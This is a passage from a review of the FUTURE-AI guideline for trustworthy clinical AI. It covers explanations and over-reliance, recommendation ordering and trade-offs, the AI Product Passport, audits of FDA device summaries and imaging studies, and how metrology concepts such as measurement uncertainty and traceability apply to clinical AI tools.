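Defenders also argue that people need reasons to contest a decision. A validation study can show that a tool is right 90% of the time, but not whether a particular patient's result is wrong. If the explanation shows that the tool relied on an incorrect blood pressure reading, the patient or her doctor can object. Goisauf and colleagues connect this to patients' right to know and warn that marginalised groups in particular may be denied such knowledge.

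The case for explanations is strongest during development, when engineers have time to check them and compare them with test results. It is weaker in daily practice, where a doctor with a minute for each scan cannot test an explanation's fidelity. The review discussed earlier also found that explanations do not reliably help people reject wrong advice. Validation is necessary whichever side is correct, because even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show how often the tool is right.

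Explanations might improve doctors' decisions or simply make them agree with the tool more often. Experiments can distinguish these effects only if they report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct advice that doctors accept from 85% to 95%, but also raises the share of wrong advice they accept from 40% to 70%. Suppose also that doctors always decide wrongly when they reject correct advice and rightly when they reject wrong advice.

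| | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right in 90 of 100 cases | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| Tool right in 60 of 100 cases | 75 | 69 |

The same explanation helps with the better tool and does harm with the weaker one. A trial that used only a good tool and reported only the overall result would miss the increase in over-reliance. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* notes that studies often use a single dataset and a short test period, and calls for long trials at several institutions that track how much users rely on the tool.

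### The seven general recommendations

The general recommendations apply across all six principles:

| | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| General 1 | Involve clinicians, patients, ethicists, lawyers and others throughout |
| General 2 | Protect patients' data and secure the tool against attacks |
| General 3 | Build a first version, find its weaknesses and correct them |
| General 4 | Plan the evaluation: separate test data, suitable metrics, a comparison with current practice |
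| General 5 | Identify and follow the laws that apply |
| General 6 | Investigate ethical issues specific to the tool, such as its emotional effect on children |
| General 7 | Consider effects on jobs, skills, care relationships and the environment |

Developers applying General 5 should check their tool's risk class before assuming that the high-risk duties in the European Union's AI Act apply, because two papers describe the Act's scope differently. Lekadir and colleagues write that the Act classes all healthcare AI tools as high risk. Goisauf and colleagues describe a narrower rule, under which most commercial AI devices in radiology are high risk because they fall into Class IIa or above in the EU's medical device rules. They also mention an exemption for systems used only for scientific research.

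For General 1, Lekadir and colleagues suggest advisory boards, interviews, surveys and workshops. Goisauf and colleagues likewise recommend involving all relevant groups at every stage. For example, clinicians can say when the tool should issue a warning, and patients can say what would stop them from trusting it. Goisauf and colleagues also warn that if developers consult only educated people with good digital skills, others may be unable to use the tool.

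The evidence for these benefits is thin. The 14 experts at the workshop were all academics, and the workshop did not compare tools built with and without patients' involvement. *We'll have to see how it works* (2026), an interview study of healthcare AI teams that included clinicians and coordinators of public involvement, gives some idea of what involvement is like. Many participants were new to AI research, and their expectations of what AI could do differed. One could not follow the mathematics but said, "I can still understand the thought process behind it." This suggests that people without technical training can take part if developers explain their work well, but it does not show that the resulting tools are better.

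Under Usability 1, Lekadir and colleagues suggest that a majority vote among stakeholders might help identify the most important clinical issues. If 12 of 15 people at a workshop want faster results and the other three want the tool to work for wheelchair users, who may be hard to position for a mammogram, the vote will favour speed. A team that relied on such votes could easily neglect the patients the Fairness principle is meant to protect.

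### The order of the 30 recommendations

Lekadir and colleagues also arrange the recommendations by phase:

| Phase | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Design (10) | General 1, 6, 7; Usability 1; Universality 1, 2; Robustness 1; Fairness 1; Explainability 1; Traceability 1 |
| Development (5) | Robustness 2; Fairness 2; General 2, 3; Usability 2 |
| Evaluation (8) | General 4; Universality 3; Fairness 3; Usability 4, 5; Robustness 3; Explainability 2; Traceability 2 |
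| Deployment (7) | Universality 4; Traceability 3, 4, 5, 6; Usability 3; General 5 |

A third of the recommendations apply to the design phase, before anyone has trained a model. Early work can save money because a team that learns during design that hospitals use three makes of scanner can collect images from all three, rather than risk having to retrain the model and repeat its tests after release.

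Two of the general recommendations arguably come too late. General 4, the evaluation plan, comes after development, when developers may already know which metrics make their model look good. Writing the plan during design would make them less tempted to choose those metrics. General 5, on regulation, comes in the last phase, although Lekadir and colleagues advise identifying the relevant laws early. The arrangement is more useful as a checklist for each phase than as a strict sequence, and some items, such as risk management and involving stakeholders, continue throughout.

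### Trade-offs without a rule

Following one recommendation can make another harder to follow. Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to balance the risks and benefits. Their main example is collecting patients' attributes, which serves fairness but reduces privacy. Under Traceability 1, developers rank such risks by likelihood and consequences, but they have no common scale for the consequences.

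Suppose a team collects the ethnicity of 50,000 women, and each woman has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being re-identified as a result, which is five women on average. The team also uses the data to find a bias, and correcting it detects four more cancers a year. Many people would accept this exchange, but the women who lose their privacy may not be the ones who benefit. The guideline provides no method for comparing the two harms and does not specify who should decide.

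Privacy techniques can cause a similar conflict. Differential privacy, which Lekadir and colleagues list as an option, adds random noise so that no one can tell whether a particular patient's data were used. If a hospital published the number of cancers its tool had found in each group, an error of three in that number would change the sensitivity by half a percentage point in a group with 619 cancers, but by 14 points in a group with 21. The noise would hide bias in the small groups, where it is already hardest to measure.

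Fairness can also conflict with accuracy, when correcting a bias makes the model worse overall, and explaining a result can encourage over-reliance on it. A universal formula for resolving these conflicts would probably do harm, because a missed cancer and a false alarm have different consequences in different settings. But the guideline could have recommended that developers record which option they chose, who agreed to it and what they gave up, so that an auditor could at least challenge the decision.

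Lekadir and colleagues admit that following the guideline may be expensive and could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems. They suggest sharing the costs and argue that early adoption may save money, but they give no figures. The ratings will do little to help a small developer that cannot afford to follow every recommendation decide what to do first, since 26 of the 30 are "highly recommended" for deployable tools.

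## 2025 and 2026: how the principles have been used to build and audit tools

Researchers have used the FUTURE-AI guideline mainly to design tools and the documents that accompany them, and to assess tools built by others. Members of the consortium that wrote the guideline took part in much of this work, so it is limited evidence of how outsiders would apply the guideline.

### The AI Product Passport

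The guideline has no standard form for the documentation under Traceability 2. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues, December 2025) proposed one, the AI Product Passport. Development teams use this open-source, browser-based software to record how they built a model, then export a PDF with as much detail as the reader needs. The work was part of AI4HF, an EU-funded project on AI tools for heart failure.

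Sinaci and colleagues combined three existing formats. PROV-ML tracks where data came from and how they were processed, a Model Card is a short summary of a model, and a FactSheet is a declaration by the model's supplier. At a workshop in Lisbon, the researchers also polled 21 people representing clinical, technical and patient perspectives about what the passport should contain.

| Phase | Who fills it in | What the passport records |
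|---|---|---|
| Study definition | Study owner, survey manager | Research question, staff, ethics approval, known biases |
| Data | Data engineer | Each variable and its unit, data sources, cleaning steps |
| Model | Data scientist | Algorithm, software, settings, performance measures |
| Deployment | Machine learning engineer | Hardware, software and conditions of use |
| Export | Quality assurance specialist | The finished passport, its version and a log of edits |

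A software library can send details to the passport while the model trains, so the data scientist does not have to type everything in. The team can also sign the finished document digitally, so that readers can check that nobody has altered it.

The published sample describes a model that predicts whether a patient with chronic heart failure will die within a year. According to the sample, the model is unsuitable for children, may be less accurate for groups of patients with few laboratory or heart ultrasound results, and sometimes overestimates the risk of low-risk patients when a particular measurement of heart function is missing.

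Other entries are too vague to check. The fairness entry states that the developers applied methods to reduce bias across gender and age groups, but does not name the methods or give results for any group. The sample's column for the equipment that measured each variable is blank for blood pressure. A real passport might be more complete, but the software evidently lets a team leave such gaps.

The passport covers development much better than use. Of the 22 record types that Sinaci and colleagues describe, only two concern deployment. A team can describe its monitoring plans, but no record type is specifically for the tool's later results on a hospital's own patients. The audit log shows who edited the documentation and when, whereas Traceability 5 is about logging each use of the tool. A hospital would therefore need a separate system for most of the records it should hold after a year.

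### Does the passport meet all six principles?

Sinaci and colleagues present the passport as aligned with every FUTURE-AI principle. The claim is convincing for Traceability, at least during development. Universality is about whether a tool works in new places, but their evidence for it is that users can choose how much detail to export. A model that failed at every hospital except the one that built it could still have a passport with that option.

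The researchers make the same mistake with Usability, crediting the AI tool with a property of its paperwork. The passport may well be easy to navigate, but the principle is about whether clinicians can use the tool itself and whether it does any good.

The passport paper's claims about the other three principles are more reasonable. A record of the training data can help someone spot a likely bias or a missing make of scanner, and a list of the model's inputs can help a doctor interpret its results. The passport makes these checks easier, but someone still has to do them. Karim Lekadir and Folkert Asselbergs helped write both the guideline and the passport paper, so the paper's loose reading of Universality can't be explained as an outsider's misunderstanding.

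In the workshop polls, people said what they wanted from a passport. To test its value, researchers could give some hospital buyers a passport for a flawed tool and others the usual sales documents for the same tool, then compare how often each group found the flaw.

### Advice for developers, buyers and users

*A Review of Methods for Trustworthy AI in Medical Imaging* restores some of the imaging advice that the guideline lost when its scope widened. It covers tools that reconstruct images, outline structures, make diagnoses or plan treatment. Elnaeem adapts several recommendations for the people who use such tools, and notes that some, such as checking a tool's inputs and logging its predictions, become duties for sonographers with almost no change in wording.

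The principles are also used in health technology assessment, which gathers the medical, social, economic and ethical evidence about a drug or device, often to help decide whether a health system should pay for it. European agencies commonly use a checklist called the HTA Core Model, whose nine domains include safety, effectiveness, cost and law. In *ESR Essentials* (2024), Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues argue that this model is incomplete for AI because a tool that learns its own rules is harder to inspect than one whose rules people wrote.

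They propose filling the gaps with FUTURE-AI. Assessors describing how hospitals currently manage a disease would also record differences in patients, equipment and computer systems that could affect the tool. The ethical analysis would include ways to detect biases that appear in a tool's output even though its training data looked balanced. The cost analysis would draw on a study of how the tool affects each group of people involved.

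Kemper and colleagues want developers to start this assessment at the design stage. For example, a tool that is only as accurate as current care could still be worth buying if it saves radiologists time. A team that realises this early can design the tool for speed and measure the time saved. The advice is sensible, although Kemper and colleagues rate the evidence for it as low.

They also describe RADAR, a framework that arranges the evidence for a radiology tool in seven levels. Reliability is at level 1, accuracy at level 2 and cost-effectiveness at level 6, since there is little point in calculating the cost-effectiveness of an inaccurate tool. This order could help a small developer decide what to do first, which FUTURE-AI's ratings mostly don't help with. But when Kemper and colleagues wrote in December 2024, nobody had done a study based on RADAR.

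### The audit of FDA summaries

The largest of these audits covers devices already on the American market. Manufacturers write a public summary of each device for the FDA, describing its purpose and the evidence that it works. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, August 2026) examined how much these summaries reveal about the six principles.

They downloaded 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025. A program searched the text for words such as "fairness", "bias" and "repeatability". Seven researchers then read the passages it found and decided whether each contained meaningful evidence or only a passing mention. The team also checked summaries in which the program had found nothing, since a manufacturer can describe a relevant test without using any of the words. They excluded 586 summaries for lack of relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

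A summary needed only one suitable kind of evidence to count for a principle. The last column of this table recalculates the results for all 1,105 summaries:

| | Evidence that counted | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, uncertainty estimates, handling of missing data, tests with noise or varied scans | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Validation on several cohorts, sites or devices, or on external data | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
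| Usability | User tests, clinicians' feedback, fit with clinical work | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results by subgroup, corrections for bias | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origin of data and model, quality control, continuous evaluation, logs | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Heatmaps, highlighted regions, influence of each input | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary had evidence for all six principles, and only three had evidence for five. Salih and colleagues report that 128 of the 519 summaries they analysed (24.7%) had none. But they had already excluded another 586 because those had no evidence either, so 714 of all 1,105 summaries, or about 65%, had no evidence for any principle. It is unclear why the 128 stayed in the analysis. They may have contained one of the search words but nothing of substance.

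The share of summaries with evidence on Fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on Usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Universality peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then dropped sharply. Robustness stayed between 50.3% and 67.5%. Explainability never exceeded 5.5% and was at zero in 2023. These figures omit the 586 summaries the team excluded, so changes in how many it excluded each year could account for part of any trend.

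Salih and colleagues conclude that reporting as a whole has not meaningfully improved. They estimated that the odds of a summary covering at least three principles rose by 2% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% fall to a 19% rise. Over four years, that range runs from a 40% fall to a doubling, so the data do not establish that nothing changed.

The differences between specialties are also uncertain. In pathology, 60% of the summaries had evidence on Traceability and 20% on Explainability, far above the averages. But these percentages could come from as few as five summaries, three with evidence on Traceability and one with evidence on Explainability.

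### What a missing item can mean

A manufacturer that omits a test from its public summary may never have run the test, or may have described it only in its confidential application. Salih and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating missing evidence as proof that a device falls short.

In some cases the evidence may not be necessary. For example, the guideline does not require explanations for software that outlines structures on a scan, so a summary for such software could score zero on Explainability even though its developers had followed the guideline.

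Timing also affects the Traceability score. Four of the principle's six recommendations belong to the deployment phase, but manufacturers write these summaries to get a device onto the market. They can describe how they plan to monitor it, as Salih and colleagues recommend, but they don't yet have results to report.

The positive scores have problems too. A single test on several makes of scanner could count for both Universality and Robustness. Uncertainty estimates counted for Robustness, although the guideline puts them under Traceability 3. Much of the Usability evidence consisted of references to IEC 62366, a general standard for making medical devices easy to use. The researchers had planned to separate such references from evidence about AI, but it is unclear how many of the 136 positive scores depend on them. The researchers also do not report how often the seven reviewers agreed.

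Lekadir supervised the study, which recommends that every FDA summary include a section on trustworthy AI, structured around dimensions such as his guideline's six principles. A finding of large gaps supports that proposal, but earlier research by others also found gaps. Salih and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-cleared devices in which only 3.6% of validation datasets included information on patients' race or ethnicity.

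The audit is good evidence that hospitals cannot judge most devices on all six principles from the public summaries, but it is not evidence that the devices are untrustworthy.

### The same principles with different scoring

Two reviews of imaging research show how much the results depend on how studies are scored. In *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (July 2026), Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of large models that learn general features from many scans, which developers then adapt to particular tasks. They counted a principle as reported if a study described at least one relevant step, without assessing how well it was done. By this standard, 20 studies (29.9%) covered all six principles.

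Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025) were much stricter. In *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, they scored 325 studies on each of the 30 recommendations, with half a point for partly following one. The average was 5.1 out of 30 and the highest score was 11.5. In this table, the first two columns of figures are the share of documents with any evidence, and the last is the average share of the available points:

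| | FDA summaries | Radiology foundation models | Tumour imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 57.6% | 94% | 14% |
| Universality | 33.5% | 89.6% | 20% |
| Usability | 26.2% | 86.6% | 10% |
| Fairness | 25.0% | 50.7% | 37% |
| Traceability | 8.3% | 80.5% | 1% |
| Explainability | 3.5% | 71.6% | 4% |

The experimental foundation models are probably not far more trustworthy than the devices the FDA has cleared. Research articles have more room for detail than regulatory summaries, and the standard in the radiology review was very low. The review counted MedSAM, which outlines structures on many kinds of medical image, as covering all six principles. Yet the reviewers' note under Fairness records a large public dataset but "no subgroup analysis", so on that evidence MedSAM would have failed the Fairness criterion in the FDA audit.

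Another of the 20 was a model for detecting bladder cancer that has spread into the muscle. Its evidence for Traceability was an ethics approval, and its developers had shared neither the code nor the trained model. A third model analyses brain scans. Its evidence for Usability was that other researchers could download it, which does not show that a doctor could use it.

Vergara-Richart and colleagues were just as generous in crediting studies with Robustness and Universality. They credited 63 studies with Robustness, but by their count only four tested a model across different scanners. They credited 60 with Universality, but only 23 explicitly tested performance across different centres. The reviewers all work for Quibim, a medical imaging company, though they openly criticise the field in their review.

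Nearly all the studies in the tumour review are early research, for which the guideline highly recommends only 13 of the 30 items. Even if the average study had earned all its points on those 13 items, its score would be only 39% of the points available for them. The relatively high Fairness score makes the field look better than it is. Much of it comes from Fairness 2, on collecting patients' attributes, for which 83% of the studies earned at least partial credit, probably because medical papers routinely describe their patients.

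Spaanderman and colleagues also measured how consistently people could apply the guideline. Three reviewers independently scored the same set of papers, discussed their differences and scored them again some weeks later. Their agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A team can therefore score studies consistently once its members have agreed what each recommendation requires. But another team could interpret the recommendations differently, and the two teams' scores would not be comparable.

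### A high score and six kinds of bias

A third review shows the danger of treating such scores as a measure of quality. In *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, Dimitsaki, Natsiavas and Jaulent (2024) reviewed 36 studies that used AI for pharmacovigilance, the search for harmful effects of medicines already on sale. Most of the studies used electronic health records. The reviewers scored each study on the 12 recommendations that an earlier version of FUTURE-AI marked as highly recommended for proof-of-concept tools.

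Every study met between five and nine of the 12, and 32 of the 36 met at least half. Dimitsaki and colleagues take this as a sign of "relatively high research quality", but their own assessment of bias suggests otherwise. They found that 21 studies had selection bias, in which the data under-represent some of the patients the model is meant for, and 17 had confounding, which can make a drug look harmful when something else, such as another illness, caused the harm.

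One of the three studies with the highest score, nine out of 12, appears in six of the seven categories of bias. This is possible because the Fairness criterion required researchers to identify possible sources of bias, so they could meet it by naming a bias they had not corrected.

The studies that came closest to practice also scored about the same as the others. According to the review's detailed table, five of the 36 tested their model in a clinical setting, although the text gives the number as four in one place and six in another. Those five met an average of 7.0 recommendations, compared with 7.2 for the other 31. This shows no sign of a relationship between clinical testing and score, but there are too few studies to rule one out.

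### From documents to patients

All four audits scored documents. Basile and colleagues explain the limits of this by distinguishing reporting, which lets readers see what researchers did, from methodological rigour, which depends on the study's design, data and validation. Outside reviewers can rarely watch developers at work, so they have used FUTURE-AI as a reporting checklist, which Lekadir and colleagues did not intend.

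Such a checklist gives credit for publishing a test, whatever the result. In the Swiss study, one tool missed a third of the cancers on Philips images. If its manufacturer published that result in its FDA summary, it would earn credit for Robustness. A competitor whose tool caught nearly all of them would earn none if it kept the result confidential.

Publishing the result would still be valuable, because a hospital with Philips machines could read it and choose another tool. The score discards the information that the hospital needs. A buyer can use these audits to learn what vendors tend to leave out and then ask about it, but should not use the scores to rank tools.

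None of the four audits tested whether tools with higher scores are better for patients. Spaanderman and colleagues scored 325 studies and could have taken a first step by comparing the scores with the models' accuracy. However, they collected accuracy figures only for the 20 highest-scoring studies with external validation, because they considered the figures in low-scoring studies unreliable. That is a good reason to leave those figures out of a summary of the field, but without them, their data cannot be used to test whether higher-scoring models work better.

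Even a clear link between scores and accuracy would be hard to interpret. A wealthy company can afford to follow more of the recommendations, but it can also afford better training data, which might be why its tools perform well.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could give the same mammogram tool to 40 screening centres and randomly assign 20 of them to follow Universality 4 and Traceability 4, which means testing the tool on their own patients before using it and auditing it regularly once it is in use. The other 20 would install the tool in the usual way. If the first group had fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, with no more false alarms, that would be direct evidence that following these two recommendations helps patients. The trial would have to be very large, because at the rate in the Swedish MASAI trial, about 1.6 such cancers per 1,000 women,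 a group of 100,000 women would have only about 160 cases.

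## What measurement science asks of a clinical AI tool

Two teams that score the same study against FUTURE-AI may get different numbers, and there is no agreed way to decide which is right. Laboratories have a similar problem when two of them test the same patient's blood, and they handle it with metrology, the science of measurement. A fasting glucose test can illustrate the main terms of metrology. The usual threshold for diabetes on this test is 7.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).

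| Term | Meaning | In the glucose test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The quantity that the laboratory intends to measure | Concentration of glucose in the patient's plasma when the nurse took the sample |
| Certified reference material | A material with an assigned value, an uncertainty and a documented origin for both | Serum with a certified level of 6.00 mmol/L |
| Instrument calibration | Establishing how an instrument's readings relate to the values of a standard, with uncertainties | The analyser reads 6.30 on this serum, so the laboratory corrects its readings downwards |
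| Repeatability | How closely results agree when the same people use the same method and machine within a short time | Ten tests of one sample in an hour |
| Reproducibility | How closely results agree when places, people or machines differ | Tests of one sample in ten laboratories |
| Measurement uncertainty | The spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand | 7.1 mmol/L, give or take 0.3 |
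| Metrological traceability | A documented chain of calibrations from the result to a reference | From the patient's result to the analyser, the serum and a weighed amount of pure glucose |

The "give or take 0.3" comes from several sources. Suppose the certified value has a standard uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, of 0.06 mmol/L. Calibrating the analyser adds 0.08, and repeated tests of one sample scatter by 0.10. If these are independent, they combine as follows:

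√(0.06² + 0.08² + 0.10²) = 0.14 mmol/L

Doubling this gives an interval with about 95% coverage. For a result of 7.1, the interval is roughly 6.8 to 7.4, so the patient could be above or below the threshold.

The uncertainty also depends on the measurand. If the doctor wants to know the patient's usual fasting level and not just that morning's, day-to-day variation matters too. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.48 mmol/L, the standard uncertainty rises to √(0.14² + 0.48²) = 0.50 mmol/L, even though the analyser and the reported number are the same.

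### The vocabulary and the guide

Eight international organisations, including one for clinical chemistry, maintain the rules of measurement through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The committee's International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines the terms, and its Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) explains how to calculate and report uncertainty.

The third edition of the vocabulary was the first to cover chemistry and laboratory medicine. Its introduction (JCGM, 2012) assumes that the basic principles of measurement are the same in those fields as in physics or engineering. It also describes a change in the aim of measurement. Metrologists used to try to get as close as possible to a single true value, whereas the newer approach is to state a range of reasonable values. No measurement can narrow this range to a single value, because every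 definition leaves some detail unspecified. "Blood glucose", for example, could mean the level in whole blood or in plasma, where it is about a tenth higher, and a better analyser would not resolve the ambiguity.

The latest part of the guide, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), introduces the other parts. It explains why uncertainty should be stated and refers readers to those parts for methods. The methods can use statistical evidence, such as the scatter of repeated tests, and other evidence, such as the figure on a certificate.

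A verdict of "cancer" or "no cancer" has no magnitude. Metrologists call this a nominal property and say that they examine it rather than measure it. JCGM (2023) devotes a new chapter to such properties, but it is a draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition, so the official terms for what a mammogram tool does are not yet final.

### From a blood test to a risk score

Suppose a simple model uses fasting glucose to predict the chance, p, that someone will develop diabetes within five years. If x is the glucose level in mmol/L and a is a constant, the model is:

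log[p / (1 − p)] = a + 0.8x

The guide's law of propagation multiplies the uncertainty of an input by the slope of the model at that point. For this model, the slope is 0.8 × p × (1 − p), so:

u(p) ≈ 0.8 × p × (1 − p) × u(x)

If the standard uncertainty in glucose is 0.5 mmol/L, the resulting uncertainty in a predicted risk of 50% is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. For a predicted risk of 5%, it is 0.8 × 0.0475 × 0.5 = 0.019, or about two percentage points. The uncertainty is smaller at the lower risk, but it amounts to 38% of the predicted risk, compared with 20% at the higher risk.

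The law treats the model as a straight line near the patient's value. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, explain that when this is a poor approximation, the guide recommends a Monte Carlo method, which runs the model on many random values of the input and records the spread of results. For a model with one input, it is enough to put the two ends of the glucose range through the formula:

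| Predicted risk | Range from the straight-line law | Range from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% to 70% | 31% to 69% |
| 5% | 1.2% to 8.8% | 2.3% to 10.5% |

These ranges extend two standard uncertainties on either side of the estimate. If a clinic offered a prevention programme to everyone with a risk above 10%, the straight-line law would wrongly put the second patient clearly below the threshold.

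The ten points at a risk of 50% show how much the score might change if the patient gave another blood sample. The 50% itself can still be right. If developers trained the model on equally scattered readings, the training has in effect allowed for the scatter, and about half of the people with this reading may well develop diabetes. The 50% may be wrong if the readings in use are much more or less scattered than those in the training data.

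### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the model is correct, but the coefficient of 0.8 is an estimate from past patients. If its standard error is 0.1, it adds another five percentage points of uncertainty for a patient whose glucose is 2 mmol/L above the training average and whose predicted risk is 50%. Together, the two sources give about 11 points. This total leaves out uncertainty from anything the model omits, such as family history. Adel and colleagues write that uncertainty about the model itself is often larger in machine learning than in models based on physics.

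The outcomes in the training data may also be wrong. If doctors never tested some of the people who developed diabetes, the data count them as healthy, and the model will underestimate the risk however well the laboratory measures glucose. Labels can also depend on how experts make their measurements. *Metrology for data in life sciences, healthcare and pharmaceutical manufacturing* (Duncan, Smith and Romanchikova, 2023) gives preliminary results from a study of kidney biopsies. Measuring the thickness of a blood vessel's wall directly gave a different spread of assessors' scores than calculating it from the vessel's outer and inner diameters.

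A change in population can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, the tool moved to a site where the disease was rarer, and a predicted probability of 50% should have become 7.5%. A hospital there that reported "50%, with a standard uncertainty of ten points" would have missed an error of 42.5 points, more than four times the uncertainty it stated.

### Two meanings of traceability and calibration

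FUTURE-AI and metrology use the same two words differently:

| | In FUTURE-AI | In metrology |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Documenting and monitoring a tool so that people can reconstruct and audit what it did | Linking a result to a reference through a chain of calibrations |
| Calibration | Matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies, or adjusting a tool to a new site | Establishing how an instrument's readings relate to a standard |

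In the JCGM vocabulary, *metrological traceability* requires "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". A log is documentation, but it contains such a chain only if someone has calibrated the instruments.

Suppose a glucose analyser drifts until it reads 0.5 mmol/L too high. A hospital with excellent FUTURE-AI records could show which reading entered the model, which version of the model processed it and who saw the score, but not that the reading was wrong. If a laboratory instead supplied accurate, metrologically traceable readings to a model whose version nobody had recorded, the hospital could not reconstruct a disputed score. The hospital needs both metrological traceability and traceable records of the model's use, and a vendor who promises "full traceability" may be offering only one.

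Improving one kind of calibration can damage the other. Suppose the analyser already read 0.5 mmol/L too high when the developers collected their training data. The model would have learned from the inflated readings, and its probabilities could still match how often people developed diabetes. If the laboratory then corrected the analyser, every reading would fall by 0.5. A patient whose score had been 50% would now get 40%, and one at 5% would get 3.4%. The readings would now be correct, but the model would underestimate everyone's risk. A hospital that monitored only the model might mistake this for a change in its patients.

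One remedy is to store calibration data with the patient's data. Duncan and colleagues describe a project that added a scanner's monthly quality test results to patients' scan files, hoping to remove differences between machines. They found that calibration data often get lost between measurement and later processing.

### The National Physical Laboratory's work

Duncan, Adel and their colleagues work at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United Kingdom's national metrology institute. Such institutes maintain a country's measurement standards. Adel and colleagues treat a trained model as a measurement model, meaning a function that turns measured inputs into an estimate of something else. They list seven requirements for evaluating its uncertainty, which would apply to the diabetes model roughly like this:

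| Requirement | For the diabetes model |
|---|---|
| Little model bias | It is flexible enough to capture how risk really varies with glucose |
| Generalisability | It has not fitted the quirks of its training patients |
| Random effects | The stated uncertainty includes the scatter in the data |
| Insufficient data | The uncertainty grows for patients unlike those in training |
| Propagation | The uncertainty of the blood test carries through to the score |
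| Principled methods | The uncertainty has a precise definition |
| Scalable methods | The calculation remains practical for very large models |

The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because faster methods are usually less rigorous. Adel and colleagues concentrate on models that estimate a continuous quantity, whereas many clinical tools sort patients into classes. Their requirements are a good guide to what a developer should consider, but they do not provide a ready-made procedure for a mammogram tool.

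One of NPL's projects shows how much a reference can help. Thermocouples, which measure temperature through a voltage, drift when they get very hot. NPL developed one containing a small piece of metal that melts at a known temperature. A machine learning model detects when the metal begins to melt. The device then uses the known temperature to correct itself, which a mammogram tool can't do because it has no comparable reference inside it.

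Adel and colleagues also propose three dimensions for certifying an AI system: how the organisation manages it, whether it meets criteria for trustworthiness, and how its AI components perform in tests. The four audits described earlier did not cover the third dimension.

NPL now has more money for such work. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement for the UK government. Find Tender's procurement notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists the contract at £10.5 million before tax, over four years from April 2026. In March 2026 Hoffmann, in *Getting the Measure of AI*, introduced an NPL report with five guiding principles, one of which is to measure effects in the real world and not just the model. For a cancer screening tool, that would mean counting missed cancers rather than reporting an AUROC alone. The principles are still too general for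 a hospital to use to test a tool.

NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* states that most of these institutes lack expertise in the social side of AI and should find partners for it. It adds that other organisations should probably carry out the continuing assessment of individual algorithms.

### The METRIC framework

Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), has worked on the data that go into a model. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, reviewed 120 studies and found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, many with conflicting definitions or none. They reduced these to 15 dimensions in five clusters:

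| Cluster | Dimensions | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | Device error, human-induced error, completeness, source credibility | Staff round a blood pressure of 121/82 to 120/80 |
| Timeliness | Timeliness | Doctors have since changed how they diagnose the disease |
| Representativeness | Variety, depth of data, target class balance | A model for all ages has no patients under 30 |
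| Informativeness | Understandability, redundancy, informative missingness, feature importance | The same record appears twice |
| Consistency | Rule-based, logical and distribution consistency | Two devices with different calibrations supplied the data |

The framework assesses data for a particular use, so less noise is not always better. A model trained on very clean readings may perform badly on a hospital's noisier ones. This is the problem of unequal scatter in the glucose example, and a developer using METRIC would look for it before training.

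Schwabe and colleagues call METRIC's 15 items "awareness dimensions" and leave it to later work to choose a measure for each and decide what result is good enough for a given use. They also acknowledge that the true answer is usually unattainable for medical data, so no one can evaluate accuracy in the strict sense. Even metrologists sometimes mix their vocabulary with that of data science. METRIC's traceability item, for example, refers to records of how the data changed, which is close to FUTURE-AI's meaning.

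### Mammography as a test case

NPL and PTB are partners in MAIBAI, a European project on how to assess AI that reads medical images. EURAMET's *Developing a metrological framework for assessment of image-based Artificial Intelligence systems* lists eight metrology institutes among the participants. According to the University of Ljubljana's *MAIBAI*, the project runs from 2023 to 2026 and aims to test AI tools on a large shared database of mammograms. Testing every tool on the same images would remove one reason vendors' figures are hard to compare.

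The project has also examined what such a database should record. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing mammograms by features that affect their appearance, including the type of cancer, the equipment, the image processing and the thickness of the compressed breast. Developers who cannot cover every category should state which ones their tool is valid for.

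Compressed breast thickness, for example, can define subgroups by a clear measurand. It is the height of the compression paddle above the support table, usually between 20 and 100 mm. A thicker breast needs a longer exposure and higher-energy X-rays, so the image has less contrast and may be blurred. A tool could perform worse on these images even if its results by age and ethnicity looked fair.

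MAIBAI also funded an earlier version of the British audit of mammography machines, *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025). It concludes that hospitals may have to stop using an AI tool after changing equipment until they have shown that the tool still works.

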